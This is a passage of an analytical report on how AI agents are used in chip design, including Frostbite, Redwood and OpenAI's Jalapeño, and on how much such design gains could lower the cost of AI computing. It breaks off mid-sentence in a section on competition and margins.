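VerTQ has 5,129 arithmetic units. If each does one operation per clock cycle, its peak at 125 MHz is about 6.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, roughly 1/1,500 of an H100's peak for 16-bit numbers. A manufactured chip could run faster than the FPGA version, and Verkor intended VerTQ for devices such as drones and cars. But the agent's brief excluded all error handling, which a commercial chip would need.

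Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, went further with Redwood, an accelerator that runs models such as Llama and Qwen on an FPGA. The company reports that two people wrote the architectural specification and that AI designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The paper *Redwood* (2026) lists the RTL, test environments, formal proofs and firmware among the AI's work. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) reports coverage above 95 percent for every module and no hardware bugs when the design moved from simulation to the FPGA.

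Architect Labs projects that Redwood would run 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and use about 47 percent less power. R&D World notes that the Jetson figures were measured, while Redwood's are estimates for an 8 nm chip, calibrated on the FPGA. In the week of that report, Nvidia announced a successor for early 2027 with twice the performance of the Jetson Orin Nano Super. Redwood's lead therefore depends partly on whether it goes on sale before that successor.

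One trial reached a factory. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), one person directed a group of AI agents on evenings and weekends. Within five weeks, they produced a formally verified design and submitted it to a community shuttle, a service that puts many small designs on a shared wafer. This is good evidence that agents can reduce the staff needed for a small chip. But a shuttle project is smaller and carries less financial risk than a data-centre accelerator.

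### Frostbite and its baseline

Architect Labs' next design, Frostbite, is a general-purpose CPU with a new architecture. It uses interaction nets, an idea from 1990. A program becomes a graph, and the chip runs it by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer. In an ordinary CPU, any instruction may change data that another needs, so the hardware has to work out the dependencies while the program runs.

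Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) gives the example of a program that searches for ways to place five queens on a small chessboard. The program needs 3,183 rewrites, but its longest chain of dependent steps is only 262 steps, so on average about 12 rewrites can happen at the same time.

The agents read research papers, compared ideas in simple Python models, and wrote a 141-page proposal. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the team deleted the proposal after the agents had produced the first RTL, because many of its numbers had turned out to be physically impossible. Groups of agents then suggested changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the chip. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Architect Labs considered 58 ideas and kept 37.

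In pre-silicon tests on 25 programs, a cluster of four Frostbite tiles delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. The ratio was 6.02 on the 10 programs that the agents had used for tuning and 3.83 on the other 15. The lower figure is the better guide to how Frostbite would do on new programs, but it may still be a little high, because several of the unseen programs resemble the tuning ones (quicksort and mergesort, for example) and Architect Labs added five of them later.

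Frostbite also delivered 8.77 times the reference core's performance per unit of area, and its cluster is slightly smaller than that 0.895 mm² core. If both averages cover the same runs, the cluster was about 7.8 times as fast as the reference core and used about 1.7 times as much power.

Architect Labs hasn't named the reference core, for what it calls legal reasons. The core can start two instructions at once but has to take them in program order, like the small cores that handle background tasks in phones. The lead over any other core would be:

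3.83 ÷ (other core's performance per watt ÷ reference core's performance per watt)

A rival twice as efficient as the reference core would cut Frostbite's lead in performance per watt on the unseen programs to about 1.9 times. But a faster rival wouldn't necessarily be more efficient. Large server cores spend a lot of energy finding instructions they can run early, so Frostbite's lead in performance per watt could be bigger against them, though its lead in speed would almost certainly shrink. Nobody outside Architect Labs can work out these ratios without knowing which core it used as the reference.

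An AI accelerator would be the useful baseline for judging how Frostbite might affect the price of AI computing. Frostbite saves energy by removing hardware that CPUs use to manage instructions, and AI chips already omit most of that hardware, as Dally's breakdown showed. A large gain over a CPU therefore doesn't imply a comparable gain in FLOP per dollar for AI.

The comparison also can't show how much of the result came from the agents and how much from interaction nets. Separating the two would require a human team to design a chip based on interaction nets for the same test programs.

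Some practical problems could reduce the advantage. Architect Labs shrank some of the test programs, in places to a sixty-fourth of their usual size. Larger programs would put more strain on the small local memories Frostbite relies on. Programs must also be written in a language called Vine, and existing x86 or Arm software won't run. The power figures come from models, and the clock speed fell from 800 MHz at synthesis to 500 MHz in the final layout. Architect Labs plans to check its estimates against real chips and expects this to take several tape-outs.

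### What the design-tool companies offer

*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all sell chip-design agents built largely on Nvidia's software. The agents differ in how much they do unsupervised, but all of them rely on older tools to check their work.

Synopsys has announced Autopilot, part of its AgentEngineer line. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, describes it as seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and data. Synopsys plans to make it generally available by the end of 2026.

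Synopsys is also working with OpenAI on a model that will operate its design tools directly (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) adds that the model is meant to read the tools' output and keep revising a design to improve its speed, power and area. OpenAI will get licences for Synopsys tools to develop the model, and the companies will share the revenue. They are doing early technical work with customers.

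Siemens released its Questa One Agentic Toolkit in February 2026, at first for early-access customers. It lets coding agents such as Claude Code use Siemens' verification tools to write RTL, plan tests and find bugs.

These announcements describe features but don't establish how much faster a team finishes a chip or whether the chip is better. Sales give some indirect evidence. ChipAgents, a start-up whose agents work inside customers' existing tools, had more than 120 semiconductor companies as customers by mid-2026. According to expert interviews reported by 虎嗅网, Analog Devices pays it a fixed $5 million a year plus usage fees, which could rise from under $5 million to around $20 million. That is about what Analog Devices spends with one of the large tool companies. A customer would be unlikely to pay that much for a tool with no practical value, but the tool could be saving labour without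 improving the chips.

Adoption is slow by the standards of AI. A typical trial involves fewer than ten people and lasts 12 to 18 months before the customer decides whether to expand it. Agents released in late 2026 may therefore have little effect on commercial chips before 2028.

### Why feedback may limit design

Agents can produce ideas and RTL far faster than engineers can, but someone still has to find out which are good. *Why Classical Architecture Loops Strain* (2026), from the Harvard book on AI-assisted design, argues that trusted feedback is the bottleneck. A team should let AI generate designs only if it has a reliable way to reject the bad ones, because otherwise the extra designs just add to the backlog of checks.

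ChipAgents estimates that verification takes about 60 percent of engineering time and writing RTL about 25 percent. By a rough calculation, if AI wrote all the RTL instantly and nothing else changed, a team could do 1.33 times as much in the same time. If verification still took as long, the team could do at most 1.67 times as much, even if all other work took no time. If AI wrote the RTL instantly and also halved the verification work, the team could do 2.2 times as much.

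Software simulation can be too slow to find bugs that appear only after a long run. In the October trial of a three-instruction core, a modified version suddenly became slower at the 238th repetition of the CoreMark test and stayed slow. At the final core's speed, reaching that repetition takes about 42 million clock cycles. The FPGA runs that many in a third of a second, but a software simulator running 10,000 cycles a second would need more than an hour. Slow simulation also limited the testing of VerTQ. Verkor wanted to test it on about 32,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) but had only enough simulation servers for 64.

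Speed and power estimates take time as well. A change that looks better after synthesis may be worse after placement and routing, which can take days to run. An agent that waits two days for each result can try only about 15 changes in a month unless it tests several at once.

Simulation can only check a circuit against its specification. For a RISC-V processor, Spike defines correct behaviour, so an agent can check its own work. A new AI accelerator has no such reference until its designers create one. If they misunderstand how customers will use the chip, the agent's design can pass every test and still not meet those customers' needs.

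Chip companies own most real designs and the records of what went wrong with them, so model developers have few commercial examples to train on, and researchers test agents mostly on small open designs. The November survey found that tests of RTL-writing methods on AI accelerators are still scarce. Even Synopsys and OpenAI may need data from chip companies, because tool makers don't own their customers' designs.

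A mistake in the layout can cost more than the agent saved. Masks for a 2 nm design cost $30 million or more, so raising the chance of a respin by 10 percentage points adds at least $3 million to the expected cost, before counting the delay. A company could reasonably reject an agent that saves $2 million in wages but raises the risk by that much. *What the Architect Owns* (2026), a later chapter of the Harvard book, therefore leaves the final decision to a human architect.

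### Proofs, faster models and cheaper labour

Despite these limits, AI can also improve the feedback. The clearest case is formal verification, which uses mathematics to check all of a circuit's possible states (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Verkor's agent tested an adder for 32-bit floating-point numbers on 918,000 examples, roughly one in 20 trillion of the about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input combinations. A proof can cover every combination, while testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

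Formal proofs used to take scarce experts a long time, and AI has greatly reduced the work involved. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* compares that five-week project with earlier verified systems that took expert teams years. Agents can also write proofs for parts of a design that a company would previously have only simulated. However, a proof shows only that the circuit satisfies the stated properties, so errors can remain if the specification is incomplete. Large designs also have so many states that engineers usually prove selected properties and simulate the rest.

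Faster approximate models, called surrogates, help with speed and power by predicting the result of a full layout run. Suppose a full run takes two days and a surrogate takes one minute. Laying out 1,000 ideas would take 2,000 machine-days, while screening them with the surrogate and laying out only the best ten would take about 21. This works only if the surrogate ranks the ideas well. AlphaChip's proxy score was a poor guide to timing, and Frostbite's first estimates were badly wrong. Teams therefore need to keep comparing the surrogate with full runs, especially when agents propose designs unlike the ones it was built on.

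Cheap AI labour helps most with the work around the design tools. In Design Conductor 2.0, verification and fixing late signals used more of the token budget than anything else, so agents are already doing much of the work that the bottleneck argument treats as fixed. They can write more tests than a human team could and rerun all of them after every change. Architect Labs reports that its system can regenerate and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change to Redwood's specification. Runs on the whole chip are the exception because the design tools themselves take longer. Adding servers can reduce that delay somewhat, and this becomes more affordable as computing gets cheaper.

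Human review is harder to scale. Verkor found it to be the main bottleneck in its trials, and its only remedy so far is to have engineers settle the important limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts. Better proofs and clearer test results could reduce how much people need to read, but a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a tape-out will probably still want its own engineers to understand the design.

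Krishna and colleagues nevertheless expect teams with such agents to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, instead of 18 to 36. Manufacturing would take as long as it does now, so buyers would get a chip in about a third of the time, although design would be six times faster. At that pace, a respin, which spends three or four months in the fab, could take as long as the original design work, so a missed bug would lengthen the schedule by a much larger proportion than it does now.

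## Chips already built with AI help

Most of the chips that AI agents have designed are too small to affect the price of AI computing. Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is a full-sized data-centre accelerator for inference, which means running trained models. OpenAI used its own models for part of the design, Broadcom turned the design into a physical layout, and TSMC makes the chip on a 3 nm-class process. Each chip has one compute die, about as large as a lithography machine can print, and six stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

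### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño in June and reported that the chip had taken nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for advanced high-performance chips. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), published by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a figure of about 16 months, counted from when OpenAI began to hire the team. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from the chip conference where OpenAI presented the design, the nine months began with the first RTL, when the architects already had a concept.

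| When | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI and Broadcom start working together |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the design team |
| Late 2024 | Architects have a concept |
| About February 2025 | Engineers start writing RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| First half of 2026 | First chips run models in OpenAI's lab |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| During 2027 | Volume production, most of it late in the year |

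The earliest date comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in an October 2025 podcast that the two companies had been working together for about 18 months (OpenAI, 2025).

Measuring the time saved requires counting from the same starting point for every chip. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by the analyst firm Futurum, considers 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out fast for a leading accelerator. Measured that way, Jalapeño took about a year, 6 to 12 months less. Krishna and colleagues give a normal range of 18 to 36 months, but they count until a chip reaches the market. If OpenAI starts deployment at the end of 2026 as planned, Jalapeño will have taken about 22 months from the first RTL, or about 30 from the first hires, both within that range.

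The quick design phase also didn't put Jalapeño ahead of its main rival. Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, reached tape-out in October 2025, only a month before Jalapeño. In August 2026, Shan and colleagues wrote that Rubin systems were starting to reach customers, while OpenAI still had only engineering samples. OpenAI expected to have a limited number of Jalapeño systems running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*. A revised version, called B0, was already in the fab and should deliver roughly 25 percent more performance per watt than the first.

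If AI saved OpenAI a full year of design work, the top of the range above, most of the chips would arrive about three and a half years after the first hires instead of four and a half. That gain is useful but much smaller than a reader might expect from the nine-month figure.

### What AI did during the design

Much of what OpenAI has disclosed concerns circuits that engineers had already designed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on the company's podcast that it gave its models components people had optimised and used large amounts of computing power to search for further improvements. As a deadline approached, the team let the search continue instead of stopping to study the results. When experts looked at the changes, they usually recognised ideas that were already on their own lists but that they might have needed another month to get to. Brockman didn't think the models had found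 anything that human designers couldn't have found. He spoke a month before tape-out, so his remarks don't cover newer models.

Agents also took over some of the repetitive work around the design tools. Futurum quotes Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, as saying his team runs hundreds of agents overnight on verification, timing and area. The agents read the logs, work out what went wrong, change the tool settings and try again. At the conference, OpenAI's engineers said they could make major changes until the day they froze the RTL. Being able to decide late could have improved the chip in ways that are hard to measure, because late decisions can take account of what the newest models need.

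The measured gains are for particular blocks. The matrix engine multiplies matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model, and the vector units handle simpler operations on lists of numbers. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI made the matrix engine 10 percent smaller and the vector units 8 percent smaller. The AI-assisted blocks also had better timing and used less power, but OpenAI gave no figures for the whole blocks. ServeTheHome mentions a 56 percent gain on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, but doesn't specify whether the gain is in speed, power or area.

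These figures are the best available evidence of AI's effect on Jalapeño's quality because they compare the AI's blocks with human versions. But OpenAI hasn't explained how much work went into the human versions, which matters because a finished block is much harder to shrink by 10 percent than an early draft.

These savings are smaller as a share of the whole die. If the matrix engine originally took up 30 percent of the die and the vector units 10 percent, the savings would shrink the die by 3.8 percent. A team could instead fill the space with more arithmetic units, and OpenAI did use AI's savings to fit more computing power on the chip. If each matrix engine is 10 percent smaller, 11 percent more of them fit in the same area. Performance per dollar has recently grown 49 percent a year, so an 11 percent gain equals about three months of progress.

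### How the finished chip performs

The gains for the whole chip are much larger. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip processes 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per second per watt of rated power as Nvidia's Blackwell-generation systems. OpenAI ran three open-weight models on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how quickly a system serves requests. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

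| Model | Nvidia system | Peak work per watt, relative to Nvidia | Peak work per chip, relative to Nvidia | Shortest time for a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.1× | 1.03 s, against 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 0.8× | 1.65 s, against 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 0.8× | 1.56 s, against 5.31 s |

The per-chip column follows from the rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. On the two larger models, one GB300 chip does more work than one Jalapeño. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* therefore accuses OpenAI of choosing the measure that favours its chip. But OpenAI has a practical reason to care about power because, according to Shan and colleagues, the electricity available to its data centres limits it more than its budget does.

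Some of OpenAI's other ratios are far higher. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300 can send a single user at most 169 tokens per second. At that speed it can serve very few users at once, and it processes only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt. At the same speed per user, Jalapeño processes 12,258 per kilowatt, 104 times as many. This difference matters to customers who will pay for very fast answers. The advantage of 1.5 to 1.9 times is more relevant for work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents.

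OpenAI supplied all the test numbers, although Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in its lab and confirmed that the models answered maths problems as accurately as on Nvidia's chips. They would have preferred their newer test, AgentX, which uses long, multi-turn conversations and is closer to how people use agents. The three models tested are also older than those for which Nvidia and AMD have published results. On the other hand, Jalapeño drew no more than 550 watts in the tests, so dividing by its 700-watt rating may understate its efficiency.

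Jalapeño's lead also depends on software. Many operators use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. OpenAI didn't use it on Jalapeño. When OpenAI's comparison included speculative decoding for the GB300 on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in peak work per watt fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times.

### Jalapeño and Rubin

Jalapeño has newer memory than Blackwell, which makes Blackwell easier to beat. Rubin uses HBM4, as Jalapeño does, but OpenAI published no comparison with it. Shan and colleagues therefore compared the two using results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave released in July. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin, and almost the same output per dollar when counting the full cost of owning and running the system.

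Rubin used speculative decoding in this comparison and Jalapeño didn't. Shan and colleagues expect the method to make Jalapeño's tokens cheaper still, since it typically cuts the cost per token to between a third and a fifth of what it was. Some kinds of work will probably save less. The method raised the GB300's peak work per watt by only a little over a tenth, because a chip already serving many users at once has less idle capacity to use.

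Rubin's results came from early samples with immature software, so its figures should improve too. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, claims larger savings. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* reports his claim that early Jalapeño samples cut the cost of inference by about half compared with a typical AI GPU. He didn't name the GPU, and his company sells the chip.

None of these figures can go directly into a FLOP-per-dollar series. OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño to others, so the chip has no market price, and any cost per token is based on estimates. Part of its cost advantage over Nvidia's chips comes from Broadcom's lower profit margin, not from design tools.

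### Other explanations for the lead

Jalapeño's specifications account for much of its advantage over Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives its peak speed with 4-bit numbers as 13.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, compared with 15 × 10¹⁵ for Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300. Jalapeño has half the rated power, so its peak speed per watt is about 1.8 times as high. Its memory bandwidth per watt is 3.9 times as high, because it can read 15.4 terabytes per second, compared with about 8 for Blackwell Ultra.

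A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast it generates text. With these specifications, Jalapeño should beat the GB300 on work per watt even if it made no better use of its hardware than the GB300 does. Memory makers developed HBM4, and TSMC developed the 3 nm-class process, which is newer than the one it uses for Blackwell.

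OpenAI's architects also contributed, dividing the chip into 64 core slices and pairing each with its own slice of memory so that most data travels only a short distance. A separate fast network handles the exchanges between cores that language models need most often. They also didn't have to support training, which usually needs numbers with more bits. With 8-bit numbers, Jalapeño's peak is 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about a third of what Tom's Hardware lists for Blackwell Ultra. Shan and colleagues stress that the chip is otherwise quite general and isn't tied to OpenAI's own models.

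The known gains from AI are small by comparison. If the smaller matrix engine gave Jalapeño 11 percent more work per watt, its lead without that gain would still be about 1.35 to 1.7 times, instead of 1.5 to 1.9. The 11 percent figure is generous, because extra arithmetic units don't help when the chip is waiting for memory.

OpenAI also had an unusually experienced team and partner. Ho had helped build several generations of Google's TPU and co-founded a company that made chip-verification tools, according to Optica's *Richard Ho*. Broadcom had worked on custom chips for Google and others, and had a library of ready-made circuit blocks. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), a blog analysis, gives Broadcom most of the credit for the short schedule and estimates that AI saved a few weeks. Shan and colleagues give AI more credit and take the schedule as a sign that it speeds up chip design,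 but they also mention OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and talented engineers. They point out that Microsoft and Meta have struggled with their own AI chips despite starting earlier, so hiring a chip partner with lower margins isn't enough.

Jalapeño shows that a team using AI can quickly design a competitive first chip. But as with the TPUs that use AlphaChip's layouts, there is no comparison chip designed without AI, so it is unknown how long the same team would have needed without it or how much worse the chip would have been. The human-designed versions of individual blocks allow some comparison of area, but nothing similar exists for architecture or the overall schedule. The publicly known projects are also a biased sample, because companies are more likely to publicise AI's role in projects that went well.

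Futurum suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip, already in development, reaches tape-out faster than the first, Jalapeño. A faster tape-out would be encouraging but hard to attribute to AI, because the team can reuse RTL, test programs and experience from Jalapeño. Tape-out times for several chips would be more informative, especially if OpenAI also published how many engineers worked on each.

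### Kernels written by AI

AI has also written much of the kernel code that makes Jalapeño fast. A kernel is a small, low-level program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. It determines which core does each part of the work, where the data goes and when to fetch it. Jalapeño depends heavily on good kernels because its cores have to request data from memory before they need it, and if a request goes out too late, the arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives.

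Finding the best timing for every size of matrix is tedious for people. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* explains that OpenAI uses Codex, its coding agent, to search for kernels and fetching patterns that suit each case. Codex starts with a correct but slow kernel, changes it, measures the result and repeats, while automatic checks catch errors. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts the chip's speed to within 5 percent, so the agent can reject bad ideas before trying them on the chip itself.

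OpenAI reports that AI-written versions of selected parts of GPT-OSS ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. With Codex, the team also got the three public models running at high speed within two months, although none had been part of the original plan. In under two weeks, Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some response speeds. These gains came quickly partly because the software was new. Nvidia's engineers have been tuning kernels for its GPUs for years, so AI would probably find less to improve there.

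A better kernel can't raise the chip's peak speed, which depends only on the hardware:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

Speeding up parts of a model on an existing chip can only reduce the time that the chip's arithmetic units spend idle. Suppose a model runs at 30 percent of peak, and the parts to be sped up take 60 percent of its running time. If AI makes those parts 1.65 times as fast, the whole model runs 1.31 times as fast and reaches 39 percent of peak. The owner gets 31 percent more computation for the same money, but a price series based on peak speeds doesn't include this gain.

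Like a better algorithm, a better kernel immediately helps every chip a company already owns. But a program that already runs at 39 percent of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.6 times as fast, or less if memory bandwidth limits it.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU

Google DeepMind has used AI for both kinds of work. Its AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is a coding agent that proposes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. It made an important kernel for training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster on average. The kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so the total fell by 1 percent.

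AlphaEvolve also changed the RTL of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU's matrix multiplier, removing bits that the circuit didn't need. Google's engineers confirmed that the new version was correct and included it in the design of an upcoming TPU.

This is one of the few cases where the outcome without AI is known. According to Google DeepMind's white paper, the synthesis software found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would have had the improvement anyway. AlphaEvolve made it earlier, in code that engineers can read. If the white paper had left out the synthesis software's result, an outside observer could easily have credited AlphaEvolve with a smaller circuit.

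### Results from commercial tools

Many chip companies use AI through commercial design tools that are older than language-model agents. Synopsys' DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus run layout software many times with different settings, using reinforcement learning and other search methods to find the combinations that produce faster, smaller or lower-power layouts. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* gathers results from customers that agreed to be named.

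| Customer | Tool | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, on its 2 nm process | DSO.ai | 12% faster, 25% less power, 5% less area |
| MediaTek | Cerebrus | 6% less power, 5% less area, over 50% higher productivity |
| Renesas | VSO.ai, Synopsys' verification tool | A tenth as many gaps in test coverage, 30% higher productivity |

Samsung's saving in power is large, but it is unclear from the summary what the earlier layout was like or whether all three gains came from the same design. The 5 percent savings in area are closer to the results for individual blocks in Jalapeño. Companies also choose which results to publish. Many customers find that the tools do no worse than engineers who tune the settings by hand, so using them saves labour but doesn't improve the chip.

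AI design tools are already widespread. Cadence's customers had used Cerebrus for more than 1,000 tape-outs, up from 180 two years earlier, and the ten largest designers of digital chips have all adopted it. These tools have therefore probably contributed to recent growth in FLOP per dollar.

Nvidia has automated another task in-house, the design of standard cells. Dally told Communications of the ACM that this used to take 8 to 10 people weeks or months, and that an AI system now does it overnight on a single GPU. But the task is a small part of designing a GPU. Even if ten people had spent a whole year on it, their work would be only a third of a percent of the 3,000 person-years that Dally estimates for a new GPU.

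As chips become more complex, the extra design work can also use up the labour that AI saves. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* estimates that chip complexity grows by about 50 percent a year and designers' productivity by about 20 percent. At those rates, the work needed for a leading chip increases by a quarter every year. A one-time productivity gain of 50 percent, like the one MediaTek reported, would offset less than two years of that increase.

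## Cost accounts: how much of the price of compute design can change

Smaller circuits and cheaper design projects lower the price of computing only to the extent that silicon and engineering contribute to it. Both contribute little to the price of current AI chips. Memory accounts for most of the production cost, and the seller's margin makes up most of the price.

### What goes into the price of a chip

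The best public cost breakdown is for Nvidia's B200, the Blackwell GPU with two processor dies. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the estimates in the table. The last column is based on a price of $35,000, the midpoint of the reported range of $30,000 to $40,000.

| Part | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
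| HBM | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Dies and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Processor dies | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing | About $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Total production cost | $6,400 | 100% | 18% |
| Left for design, software, overheads and profit | $28,600 | | 82% |

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin is lower, about 73 percent, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, whose other parts probably have lower margins.

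When a package fails its tests, the dies and memory inside it are lost. The $1,000 estimate implies that about one package in five fails, though Epoch AI allows for 5 to 35 percent. Including the dies lost this way, the silicon in each working B200 costs about $1,140, or 18 percent of the production cost.

Epoch AI estimates that processor dies made up 13 percent of the combined component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025. Memory's share had risen from 52 to 63 percent in less than two years, and memory has become much more expensive since. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports a forecast of $53 per gigabyte for HBM4 in 2027, compared with about $15 for the B200's memory. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so at that price its HBM alone would cost about $15,300, more than twice the cost of making an entire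 B200.

Architects can affect more than the cost of the silicon, since they decide how much memory a chip carries and how many dies it needs. A tool that improves the layout of a finished architecture cannot change either.

### From the chip to the data centre

Accelerators also need servers, networks, buildings and power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs costs $7.8 million, with each GPU priced at $55,000. The GPUs therefore make up about half the price of the rack.

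Estimates of the cost of a whole data centre vary. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the broker Bernstein puts a gigawatt of Blackwell capacity at $35 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a figure of $47 billion for Rubin from the chairman of Foxconn, which builds the servers. Part of the difference comes from what the gigawatt includes. Epoch counts only the power that reaches the servers, and its figure drops to about $30 billion per gigawatt if the whole site's power is counted.

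To compare equipment with electricity, the purchase price has to become a yearly cost. Epoch AI does this with factors that depend on how long the equipment lasts and what the money invested in it could earn elsewhere:

yearly cost = 0.24 × computing equipment + 0.13 × buildings and power systems + electricity

Applying these factors to Bernstein's capital costs gives a rough breakdown for one gigawatt.

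| Item | Capital cost | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $13.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 45% |
| Networking and other computing equipment | $6.5 billion | $1.6 billion | 21% |
| Buildings, power and cooling systems | $14.8 billion | $1.9 billion | 26% |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion | 8% |

The electricity figure uses Epoch's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71 percent. Bernstein gets $1.3 billion because it assumes 15 cents and, apparently, a full load all year. The table leaves out maintenance, staff and taxes. Epoch's own model includes them and uses different equipment prices, for a total of $8.5 billion a year.

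By this breakdown, processor silicon accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the yearly cost. Power efficiency matters more, since a chip that did the same work with 10 percent less power could cut that cost by up to 3.4 percent if the owner also built smaller power and cooling systems to match. Performance matters most, because faster chips spread every cost in the table over more computation. If each chip did 10 percent more work for the same price and power, the cost of each computation would fall by 9 percent.

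### Spreading the cost of design

Estimates of what it costs to design a leading chip differ widely. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a Reuters estimate of $500 million for OpenAI's chip. The consultancy IBS estimated $725 million for a large 2 nm design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. SemiAnalysis considers widely quoted design costs far too high, and has worked with start-ups that made 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software and tape-out. The high and low figures could both be right, because a start-up's 7 nm chip may be a much simpler project than a 2 nm accelerator.

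The table assumes a one-off cost of $500 million and a production cost of $6,400 per chip, the same as the B200's.

| Chips made | Design cost per chip | If AI halves it | Reduction in total cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | 44% |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $250 | 4% |

Nvidia's best-selling chips ship in volumes well beyond the last row. Epoch's cost estimate assumes shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell GPUs, so a $500 million design would add about $105 to each. Halving the design cost would save 0.15 percent of a $35,000 price. Even a $2 billion design would add only about $420 per chip.

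OpenAI aims to run 10 gigawatts of computing on its own chips by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). If each chip took 1.4 kilowatts, which is twice Jalapeño's rated power to allow for servers and cooling, that would be about seven million chips. Five separate designs at $500 million each would then add about $350 to the cost of each chip.

AI can't remove the whole one-off cost, because the factory still has to make the masks. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts a leading-edge mask set at $40 million and a respin at $50 million to $100 million. Sellers of design tools also keep some of the savings. Synopsys reported that contracts renewed with AI features bring in about 20 percent more revenue.

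### What a smaller matrix engine is worth

Suppose the matrix engine covers half of a processor die and AI makes it 10 percent smaller, the reduction OpenAI reported for Jalapeño. The die then shrinks by 5 percent. If the die accounts for a fifth of the cost of the finished package, the saving is:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percent

For a B200, this comes to about $57. If Nvidia passed all of it on to buyers, the price would fall by 0.16 percent, equivalent to a day or two of progress at the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year.

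Designers can fill the saved space instead of shrinking the die. If everything on a die takes up 5 percent less space, the same die can hold about 5 percent more of everything, including arithmetic units. That gain equals six or seven weeks of progress and is worth about 30 times as much to buyers as the savings on silicon from a smaller die. The gain is smaller if memory or power already limits the chip.

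### Could cheaper design squeeze margins?

These sums could understate the value of cheap design, because they take today's sellers and products as given. Nvidia's margin on a B200 is more than four times its production cost. If cheaper design allowed more companies to offer good accelerators, competition could lower prices much more than smaller dies would. The relationship is:

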